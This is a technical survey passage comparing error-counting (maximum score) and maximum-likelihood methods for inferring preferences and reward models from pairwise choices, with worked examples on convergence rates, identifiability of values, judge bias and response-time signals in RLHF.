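Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that with n choices, the error in maximum score estimates shrinks only as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for maximum likelihood. Making an estimate ten times as precise therefore takes 1,000 times as much data with maximum score, but 100 times as much with maximum likelihood. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) lists the conditions for their result as the zero median and bounded, smooth feature distributions.

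The worker's offers show where the cube root comes from. Suppose the employer makes n offers spread evenly between 10 and 40 dollars, and the logistic model is true with w = 22.7 and s = 4.3. Take a candidate value that is too high by δ dollars, where δ is small. Its predictions differ from the true ones only for offers between w and w + δ, which are a fraction δ/30 of the total. The worker is almost indifferent to those offers, so each of them adds only about δ/(4s) expected errors. Altogether the candidate makes

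nδ²/(120s) ≈ nδ²/516

more errors than the true value, on average. By chance, though, the gap between the two error counts varies with a standard deviation of about √(nδ/30). The systematic gap exceeds the random one only when δ³ is greater than about 8,900/n. The smallest mistake the data can reliably expose therefore shrinks with the cube root of n.

Based on the known spread of its limiting distribution, the error count needs about 1,200 offers for a standard error of one dollar and about 1.2 million for ten cents. Maximum likelihood needs about 140 offers for the first and 14,000 for the second. It needs fewer because it also uses offers far from w, inferring w from their acceptance rates and the assumed curve. The error count gets nearly all its precision from offers close to w.

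An abrupt change in the worker's behaviour at w would change the rate. If acceptance jumped from a quarter to three quarters there, every offer in the band would add about half an expected wrong prediction, however small δ was. By the same reasoning, the error in the estimate of w would then shrink in proportion to 1/n. Manski and Thompson observed this before the theory existed. In their simulation with such a jump, the spread of the estimates fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n. In four of their other five simulations, it fell in proportion to n raised to a power between −0.36 and −0.40, and in the fifth the power was −0.24.

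Manski and Thompson cite a 1984 result by Gary Chamberlain, who showed that under Manski's assumptions no estimator can reach the n^(−1/2) rate while behaving uniformly well across the models those assumptions allow. Achieving both requires assuming more about the noise.

Kallus describes one such assumption, that the link function is unknown but the same for every comparison. An analyst can then compare pairs with each other, because people should choose the better option more reliably in the pair with the larger utility difference. For linear utility, this method recovers the n^(−1/2) rate without assuming a logistic curve. However, it loses the error count's main advantage, because it fails when some comparisons are noisier than others for reasons unrelated to the utility difference.

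Error bars are also hard to compute for maximum score estimates. Their limiting distribution isn't normal, and Horowitz (1992) remarks in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* that applied researchers can't use it for inference. The usual fallback is the bootstrap, in which the analyst re-estimates the weights on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the estimates vary. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) says the ordinary bootstrap can behave erratically for such estimators and proposes a replacement. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) develops another for all cube-root estimators.

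### Smoothing the count

Horowitz's remedy was to replace the sudden jump from right to wrong with a gradual one. If a prediction has margin m, positive when it is correct and negative when it is wrong, the smoothed count can charge

1 / (1 + exp(m/h))

for it. The charge is near zero for a clearly correct prediction, one half for a tie and near one for a clearly wrong prediction. The bandwidth h sets how gradual the change is, and the analyst makes it smaller as the data grow, so that in the limit the smoothed count becomes the error count. (Horowitz's method allows other smooth steps besides this one.)

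Smoothing helps only if the choice probabilities change smoothly near indifference. Kallus gives the rate as n^(−k/(2k+1)), where k measures how many times one can differentiate the choice probabilities. With k = 2, ten times the precision takes about 320 times the data, and with k = 4 about 180 times. The figure stays above 100 for every finite k. The smoothed estimates also have a normal limiting distribution, so the usual standard errors and tests apply. If the worker's acceptance rate jumps at w, the smoothness condition fails, but the plain error count then already converges quickly.

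The smoothed penalty's formula resembles the logistic choice probability, but maximum likelihood and smoothed counting treat large mistakes differently. The likelihood penalty for a wrong prediction keeps growing with the margin, while the smoothed penalty never exceeds one. A single badly mistaken choice can therefore change a likelihood fit substantially but has little effect on a smoothed count.

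Replacing the step with a concave score would be convenient because a concave score has no false peaks. Aouad and colleagues warn that using the logistic log-likelihood as that score brings back the standard RLHF fit, which depends on a correct model. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which strictly concave scores recover the right direction, with n^(−1/2) convergence and a normal limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe these conditions as nontrivial, and Chamberlain's result implies that they must rule out some of the noise that Manski's assumption allows.

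### Finding the best fit

The error count is also hard to minimise. It is a step function of the weights, flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show how to change the weights to improve the fit. Each comparison divides the possible weights into those that predict it correctly and those that don't. With two weights, 1,000 comparisons create at most 2,000 regions, and a computer can check them all. With six weights, there can be more than 16 trillion. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Ben-David, Eiron and Long (2003) that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

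Manski and Thompson's program searches along one line at a time, because that is easy. Starting from some weights, it picks a direction of change and calculates where each comparison's prediction would flip. It sorts these points, counts the errors in each interval between them, and moves to the middle of the interval with the fewest. It repeats this in other directions until nothing improves, then tries random directions in case it has missed something. Even then, it can't guarantee that it has found the minimum number of errors. On a 1985 minicomputer, a problem with 1,000 choices and six weights usually took less than a minute.

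Integer programming can give that guarantee. The analyst introduces a variable e(i) for each comparison, equal to 1 if the model may get that comparison wrong and 0 if it must get it right. The task is then to minimise Σ e(i) subject to

y(i) θ·d(i) ≥ 1 − M e(i) for every i,

where M is a number large enough to cancel the requirement whenever e(i) is 1. The solver splits the problem into cases and drops any case that cannot beat the best solution so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no other weights make fewer errors. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with each added comparison, so the method suits hundreds of choices better than the hundreds of thousands that train a reward model.

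For reward models, Aouad and colleagues use a smoothed step and make it steeper as training proceeds, which engineers call annealing. The table applies this smoothed step to the six offers, with margins in dollars.

| Bandwidth h | Smoothed count at w = 17.5 | At w = 22.5 | At w = 27.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| 1 dollar | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| Near zero | 1 | 2 | 1 |

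At a bandwidth of 5 dollars, the single best value is about 23.8, close to the maximum likelihood estimate. At 1 dollar, there are two best values, one in each of the intervals where the error count is lowest. A search that starts at 23.8 and follows the slope as the bandwidth shrinks ends in the upper interval, with one wrong prediction. That is a correct minimum, but the search doesn't show that values between 15 and 20 fit equally well. With thousands of weights instead of one, the search can also get stuck at a fit that isn't the best.

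### Discarding choices until the rest are consistent

Economists counted errors for another reason, to learn how far people's choices depart from any consistent preference. The Houtman-Maks index, introduced in 1985, is the smallest number of choices one must discard so that a single preference could explain the rest. Someone who picks film A over B, B over C and C over A has an index of one, because dropping any one of the three choices breaks the cycle.

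For choices between pairs, the index is the lowest error count that any ranking of the options can achieve. Restricting the reward class can raise that minimum but not lower it. Suppose a person makes 100 choices, at least 8 must be discarded to make the rest consistent, and the best linear utility mispredicts 20. Any fixed ranking would make at least 8 errors, so the other 12 come from requiring the utility to be linear. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) use a different measure of misfit to separate inconsistency from misspecification in this way, for choices people make within a budget.

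The index depends on which preferences the analyst is willing to consider. Accepting an extra hour for 20 dollars and refusing it for 25 is inconsistent only if the analyst assumes that more money is better. In that case the index is one, and the analyst can discard either the acceptance at 20 or the refusal at 25. Without that assumption, the six offers form no circle and the index is zero.

### Recovering a preference without a formula for utility

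In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) turn the error count into a general method for learning a preference. The analyst specifies a class of possible preferences, which needn't come from a weighted sum, and picks the one that contradicts the smallest share of the observed choices. They call this the Kemeny-minimising estimator, after a measure of the distance between rankings. They prove that it converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows, under certain conditions on the errors, the questions and the class.

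The condition on errors is the same as Manski's, that a subject who strictly prefers one option chooses it with probability above one half. The analyst doesn't need to know the error rates, which can differ for every pair of options. The questions must be drawn at random, cover every part of the range of options, and almost never present two options that the subject values exactly equally. If ties came up often, the choices would identify only a set of possible preferences.

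The class must satisfy two further conditions. First, every preference in it must be what Chambers and colleagues call locally strict. This means that whenever a subject finds x at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the preference is strict. The condition excludes broad regions of indifference. Without it, an analyst could explain any data by supposing that the subject is indifferent between all options.

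Second, the class must be closed, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class approaches a limit, the limit is in the class too. In the paper's example of why this matters, a subject chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. A rival utility equals 1 at zero, falls steeply to 0 at 1/k, then climbs steadily back to 1. If every number the subject has seen is greater than 1/k, the rival predicts all the choices correctly, yet it ranks zero equal to the best option. However many non-zero numbers the experiment includes, this happens when k is large enough. As k grows, the rivals approach a preference that is indifferent between zero and everything else. That limit is not locally strict, so a closed class of locally strict preferences can't contain the whole sequence.

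Analysts can meet this condition by limiting how sharply utility can change. For choices about consumption over time, Chambers and colleagues require the value of an extra unit to stay between two fixed positive numbers and the discount factors to stay above a fixed minimum. The analyst no longer needs the assumptions about the link function but still has to make assumptions about the shape of the utility.

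Chambers and colleagues also bound the amount of data needed when the class of preferences isn't too rich, meaning that its members can produce every possible pattern of answers only up to some fixed number of questions. Let r(η) be the smallest increase in the expected error rate from adopting a preference at distance η from the truth. The number of choices required is at most of the order of 1/r(η)². For the worker, a mistake of δ dollars raises the expected error rate by about δ²/516, so the bound grows as 1/δ⁴, and ten times the precision could take 10,000 times the data. Kim and Pollard's analysis reduces this to 1,000 times for smooth linear models. The general bound is looser because it covers many more kinds of preference.

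These results all require the assumption that people usually choose what they value more. If a person chooses B over A 60 percent of the time, the estimator ranks B above A for that person. It would do the same for someone who prefers A but picks B by mistake 60 percent of the time, because the recorded choices would be the same.

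## The view that neither objective identifies values without a model of human error

Maximum likelihood and the error count both assume that people choose the better option more than half the time. Critics of both methods point out that no record of choices can confirm this, because a mistake that people usually make looks the same as a preference.

Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers to medical questions. In each pair, answer A is correct but cautious, and answer B is wrong but sounds confident. The judge wants correct answers but mistakes confidence for knowledge, and so picks B 60 percent of the time. Maximum likelihood estimates that B's utility exceeds A's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Minimizing the number of wrong predictions also ranks B above A, because the judge picks B more often, so both methods rank the wrong answer higher even though the judge values correct ones.

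More data only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion that B is better. The standard error of the estimated difference falls from about 0.20 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, so the estimate goes from two standard errors above zero to twenty. A Bayesian analyst who starts with even odds and assumes that the judge picks the better answer 60 percent of the time would reach odds of about 3,300 to one in favour of B after seeing it win 60 of 100 comparisons.

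An analyst who knew about the bias could correct for it. Manski and Thompson's weighted count allows for a known bias, and a likelihood model can include a term for confident tone. But a judge who simply liked confident answers would also pick B 60 percent of the time, so the analyst can't tell from these choices how large the correction should be.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a decision procedure

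Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They suppose that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation (the person's policy) and how the world responds to each action, so further observation adds nothing. The analyst then tries to explain the policy with two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals the observed policy.

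Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with the observed policy. For any reward function R, let p be the planner that ignores the reward it receives and always produces the observed policy. Then p(R) is that policy, so R is compatible with it.

Suppose a man smokes whenever someone offers him a cigarette. The table gives four explanations for his behavior and what a system trying to help him would do under each.

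| Decision procedure | Reward for smoking | Reward for refusing | Help the system would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Offer cigarettes |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Hide cigarettes |
| Always smokes, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | None |
| Picks the higher reward, but craving adds 2 to smoking | −1 | 0 | Help him quit |

All four explanations predict every choice with certainty, so they have the same likelihood and the same error count. A friend who had heard the man say he wanted to quit would choose the last one. But his statement is also behaviour, and to interpret it the analyst needs a theory of when people mean what they say.

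A person's sequences of actions determine the reward only up to a potential, but an analyst can remove that ambiguity by watching the same person in different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains no matter how many environments the analyst observes, because a wrong reward paired with a suitable planner can reproduce the person's behaviour in all of them.

The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, the value a system loses by not following the best policy for the true reward. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the maximum regret. Since every reward fits the person's behaviour, observing the person can't rule that reward out. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't give its probability.

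### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, and one might hope this would eliminate the odder rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

Applying p to R produces the policy, so any pair that fits contains a description of the policy and can't be much simpler than it. From the policy, we can build a reward that gives 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to every other action, and combine it with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair fits, and it takes only a few more lines of program than the policy does. The same is true if we reverse both the reward and the planner, or combine a reward of zero with the planner that ignores rewards. These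 three pairs, shown in the first three rows of the table, are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

A similar construction shows that simplicity can't distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite. Let (p, R) be the true pair, and define a new planner −p that reverses the sign of any reward before passing it to p. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

so the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour. Describing it takes only two extra minus signs. A person who pursues R with ordinary human failings and a person who wants the opposite of R but plans backwards are almost equally simple.

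Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it seems to sway them more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture were false, the true pair would only tie with the degenerate ones, and simplicity still couldn't separate R from −R.

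The results also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their theorem fails in a language designed to give the true pair the shortest possible code. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This seems a mild assumption, because anyone who designed a language to favour the true pair would need to know that pair already.

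### Good predictions from the wrong values

A model in which a smoker always does what he likes least is implausible, and in practice analysts use more plausible ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the most common models in inverse reinforcement learning, which assume that a person acts optimally, chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, or maximises a form of entropy. They add that the true relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

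A plausible model can still lead to the wrong values, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong because it misdescribes how the person pursues the goal, counting wrong predictions favours the model with the wrong values.

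Maximum likelihood can make the same mistake for a different reason. Suppose the model on which the person enjoys boring tasks gives those tasks a probability of 99 percent every day. Its total penalty is about 5.6, most of it from day 100. The model with the right goal predicts daily habits less confidently, giving the person's actual action a probability of 94 percent every day, including day 100. It makes no wrong predictions, but its total penalty is about 6.2, so maximum likelihood selects the model with the wrong values. At 95 percent a day, the penalty would be about 5.1 and maximum likelihood would select the model with the right goal.

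Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to object that richer data would favour the right model, since someone working towards a goal does the boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. But they point to the history of language modelling, where linguists expected models that represent sentences as trees to predict text better than models that use only the preceding words. The simpler models did better on log-likelihood, even though they left out the structure that linguists thought produced the sentences.

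They also simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The learner is told how unpleasant the work is for her and estimates how much she values finishing. One version assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to finishing not being worth the effort to her. When she finally does the task, the estimate returns almost to where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. A second version allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate effort and rewards, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. It does better because the researchers included the right bias among its possible explanations.

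Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* discusses a plan for building helpful AI by observing what a user says and does, inferring the user's preferences, and then improving the world according to them. The "easy" version of the problem grants the system unlimited computing power and unlimited data about behaviour. Even then, predicting behaviour perfectly is not enough, because the system must find a better policy than the one it learned from. A perfect predictor of the medical judge would pick the confident wrong answer 60 percent of the time. To improve on the judge, a system needs information about which of the judge's choices were mistakes.

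### When people do not notice what matters

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the argument to the comparisons used in RLHF. A judge who chooses between two answers 50-50 may value them equally, or may have missed an important difference. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing replaces it with

log-odds of choosing B over A = η + βΔ.

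Here Δ is the reward of B minus the reward of A, as the judge would assess them after considering everything relevant. Attention, β ≥ 0, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default, η, covers influences unrelated to the reward, such as the order of the answers or their format. Both β and η can vary between pairs. Xing motivates the formula with the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. When information is harder to gather, β is smaller.

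All the rows below give the medical judge a 60 percent chance of choosing B.

| Reward of B minus reward of A (Δ) | Attention (β) | Default towards B (η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 1.91 |

Xing's proposition extends this to any number of pairs. For any rewards and any levels of attention, the model reproduces every choice probability exactly if the default for each pair equals the observed log-odds minus βΔ. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't rule out any reward.

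The second half of the proposition sets all the defaults to zero. A reward then fits only if it agrees with the majority choice in every pair that has one. Any such reward fits, because the analyst can set β to the observed log-odds divided by the reward difference. Without defaults, the analyst can therefore learn from the comparisons which option in each pair is better, but not by how much. Counting errors under the better-than-half assumption gives the same information.

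Giving each pair its own attention and default adds so many free parameters that almost any theory would fit. An analyst could reasonably restrict them, for example by assuming one default for all confident answers. But the analyst can't tell from the comparisons whether this restriction is right about the judge's values, because a common default for confident answers has the same effect on choices as a common liking for them.

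Uneven attention can make maximum likelihood rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. In one of Xing's settings, judges choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 88 percent, perhaps because C's flaws are harder to notice next to A. If each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit has to match each answer's total wins. For every three comparisons, one of each pair, A averages 1.20 wins and B averages 1.28, so maximum likelihood ranks B first. Counting wrong predictions gives the correct ranking because the majority prefers the better answer in each pair.

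Xing looks for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the three-answer example, that sum is 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds did not fit this rule, compared with 2.5 percent expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing notes that the votes combine many people and many questions, which could produce the same pattern without lapses of attention. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a single score per model does not fit the votes than that lapses of attention cause the misfit.

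Xing suggests separating attention from reward by recording more than the choice. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. However, the difference was always visible, so the experiment doesn't show how long judges take when they miss a flaw entirely.

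### Using the assumptions people already share

Armstrong is more optimistic than readers might expect from his theorem. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a different Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want money and expect to win, or be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. Anyone who knew her would soon find out which, from how she responds to his flirting or what she tells her friends, but Armstrong argues that this works only because we assume she is like other people. An agent could be in love with Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money.

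People make similar assumptions about each other. For example, they agree that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong proposes extracting these shared assumptions and building them into the learner, which is why he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In the medical example, the learner could use the widely shared view that someone who wants accurate advice but picks a wrong answer for its tone has made a mistake.

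A commenter objects that the assumptions people use to read each other are no easier to identify than their preferences. Armstrong agrees, but thinks we can find both by looking inside the mind. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and he proposes treating those labels as the raw material of their preferences. Two minds that behave identically could then have different values. His theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only behaviour. But someone still has to decide which mental labels count as values, and the commenter doubts that neuroscience can find them yet. Shared assumptions also help less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over the Allais paradox.

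### Modelling what people judge

Some apparent errors may come from a wrong idea of what people are judging. In robotics and games, RLHF often asks people to compare two short clips of behaviour. Most researchers assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call its partial return. They propose instead that people prefer the clip with less regret, which here means how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

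regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that one could still collect from a given position. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before it crashes. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the crash hasn't happened yet. The second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

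Regret also makes choices more informative. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and playing safe gives zero. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A judge who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so the choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A judge who always prefers lower regret, calculated from expected results when chance is involved, prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, whether it wins or loses, and playing safe when the prize is 9.

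Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose according to regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips that people rank highest show which actions are best in each situation. The proof holds for any link function under which people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time.

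To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They analyzed 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. On preferences held back from fitting, the average penalty per choice was 0.57 under the regret model, 0.62 under partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices subjects actually made. With small samples, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return. With large samples both did well, and regret was usually slightly better.

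The researchers could check the learned reward because they had chosen the reward themselves and taught it to the subjects. They also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, reasoning that these people had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. This was sensible, but it meant judging which choices were mistakes, which the researchers could do because they already knew what the subjects were supposed to want.

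The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour and that they favour good decisions over lucky results. The first assumption is false for the medical judge. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), argues that regret describes people better than partial return but acknowledges that it "does not universally describe human preferences". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead changes people's training and the interface so that their judgements fit the chosen model. If that works, the model becomes more accurate, but the analyst still has to decide in advance how people ought to judge.

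### What uncertain decisions reveal

A different reply is to look for decisions in which mistakes are unavoidable. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from not treating a patient who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it, so treating is better when q is greater than c. A doctor who treats only when the chance is above 20 percent therefore regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

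If the diagnosis were always certain, q would be 0 or 1, so every sensible doctor would make the same decisions and an observer would learn nothing about c. When patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and 369 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. So few decisions are needed because the doctor's behaviour switches abruptly at c.

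Values can still be learned from choices that contain some systematic errors. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk of a heart attack is above c, but in a hurry considers only blood pressure and heart rate. One patient has a 40 percent risk according to the full record but only 15 percent according to those two measurements, and the doctor doesn't treat. An analyst who assumes that the doctor used the full record will conclude that c is above 0.40, when the decision shows only that it is above 0.15. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the analyst knows which information the doctor uses, c can be learned as quickly as from a perfect doctor. If the analyst knows only a list of possibilities, learning c takes more data and requires a further technical condition.

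These results depend on strong assumptions. The analyst must know each patient's true chance of a heart attack, and the doctor must minimise expected cost among the decision rules considered. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes the reversed rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. That is hard to dispute for a doctor, but it is still an assumption about values that the analyst doesn't learn from the decisions. The analyst must also describe the doctor's errors specifically. If the analyst assumes only that the doctor's decisions cost slightly more than the best possible ones, even unlimited observations don't determine c.

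## Whether choice frequencies measure strength of preference

If people choose film A over film B 60 percent of the time and film C over film D 90 percent of the time, a maximum likelihood fit implies a stronger preference for C over D than for A over B. Counting wrong predictions shows only which film in each pair people prefer. Whether the conclusion about strength is justified depends on why people choose inconsistently, and each method corresponds to a different assumption about that.

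### Counting errors as a likelihood method

Suppose a person picks the worse option with the same probability e, below one half, in every comparison, however far apart the options are. If a candidate utility predicts k of n choices wrongly, its log-likelihood is

k log e + (n − k) log(1 − e).

Each extra wrong prediction replaces a log(1 − e) with a log e, which lowers the log-likelihood because e is smaller than 1 − e. The utility with the fewest errors therefore has the highest likelihood. If the analyst doesn't know e, the best estimate is k/n, the fraction of predictions that are wrong, and fewer errors still give a higher likelihood as long as k/n is below one half.

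Young (1988) made this argument for elections in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. Suppose each vote between two candidates is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half. Then the ranking that makes the votes most probable is the one that contradicts the fewest of them. This is the Kemeny ranking, after which the estimator that Chambers and colleagues studied is named.

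The error count can also work when the constant-error model is false, since Manski's assumption allows error rates to differ from pair to pair. But a constant rate is what justifies giving every wrong prediction the same weight. If the analyst knew the error rate e(i) in each comparison i, a likelihood fit would weight a wrong prediction there by log((1 − e(i))/e(i)). This weight is 2.2 when people err 10 percent of the time and 0.41 when they err 40 percent.

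On the six offers for an hour of work, the constant-error model fits best with one wrong prediction and e = 1/6, which gives a log-likelihood of about −2.70. The logistic model's best fit gives about −2.44. Both models have two free parameters, and the logistic fit makes the six answers only 1.3 times as probable, so these data barely distinguish the two models.

More offers far from the value of the hour would quickly distinguish the logistic fit from the constant-error fit. At 40 dollars, the probability of a refusal is about 2 percent under the logistic fit and about 17 percent under the constant-error fit. Twenty acceptances in a row at that price would have a probability of 70 percent under the first and 3 percent under the second. A constant error rate is a reasonable description of slips such as pressing the wrong button, but a poor one of hesitation, which one would expect to fade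 as the offer gets better.

### When some comparisons are noisier than others

Even if errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows, choice frequencies can misrepresent strength of preference when some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose there are three answers to the same question. X and Y are short and easy to compare, while Z is long and technical. Z is the best and X is the worst. The table shows what happens if judges' errors follow the logistic curve but are three times as large in comparisons with Z.

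| Comparison | True difference | Size of errors | How often judges pick the better answer | Difference in a standard logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y with X | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Z with X | 2 | 3 | 66% | 0.67 |

The logistic fit ranks Y above Z, although Z is better, and more comparisons of the same two kinds would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong ranking. The error count ranks Y and Z above X and avoids the mistake only because it does not rank Y against Z.

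Comparing Y with Z directly would expose the problem, because the logistic fit predicts that 58 percent of judges will pick Y, when in fact 58 percent will pick Z. But RLHF data seldom allow such checks because each comparison typically appears only once, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out.

One could instead estimate how noisy each answer is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which an answer's utility is normally distributed with its own mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is then

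Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A 60 percent majority means that the difference in means is about a quarter of the combined noise. It could be 0.25 with a combined noise of 1, or 2.5 with a combined noise of 10. As in simpler models, comparisons alone leave the scale and the zero point undetermined.

If Manski's assumption is all the analyst knows about the noise, choices reveal little more than which option is better, as Kallus notes.

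### Evidence on consistency and strength

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice pick the same option about 75 to 85 percent of the time on average. This average does not show whether people are more consistent when their preferences are stronger. It would be 80 percent if people erred in 11 percent of all choices, whatever the options. It would also be 80 percent if they answered 60 percent of the questions the same way every time and tossed a coin for the rest. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a separate measure of how strong each preference is.

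Response time is one possible measure of strength of preference. In the rotated-bar experiment that Xing used, people took longer when the bars were nearly equally close to the target. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which faster choices indicate stronger preferences, but they warn that some people are quicker than others and some tasks take longer to read. Their method, ResponseRank, therefore compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices, and uses only their order.

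Suppose an annotator makes two choices, the first faster than the second. Let d1 and d2 be the model's reward differences between the chosen and rejected answers. ResponseRank gives this record the probability

exp(d1)/(exp(d1) + exp(d2) + 1) × exp(d2)/(exp(d2) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero, ranked last. Ranking it last pushes both real differences to be positive during training, so the model also learns which answer won. The record has a probability of 49 percent if d1 is 2 and d2 is 1, but 22 percent if the values are swapped. Training therefore tends to give the faster choice the larger difference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

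In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data. But the researchers had built the link between speed and strength into the simulated choosers. A harder test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four judgements of each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on it with different signals of strength and scored them on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether a reward model picks the better answer.

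| Signal of strength | Result compared with the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|
| Response time | Not useful |
| Annotator's own rating ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 percentage points better, which could be chance (p = 0.41) |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |

Response times may have failed because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which made the recorded times longer and a less reliable measure of preference strength. Using agreement matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

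Agreement among annotators is a choice frequency, so this result supports the view that frequencies contain useful information beyond which option won. It is weaker evidence that they measure strength of preference, because RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, which it can do with the wrong margins. Agreement could also help just by showing which labels are reliable. Kaufmann and colleagues propose testing strength directly by correlating true and estimated utility differences, but real datasets don't contain true utilities.

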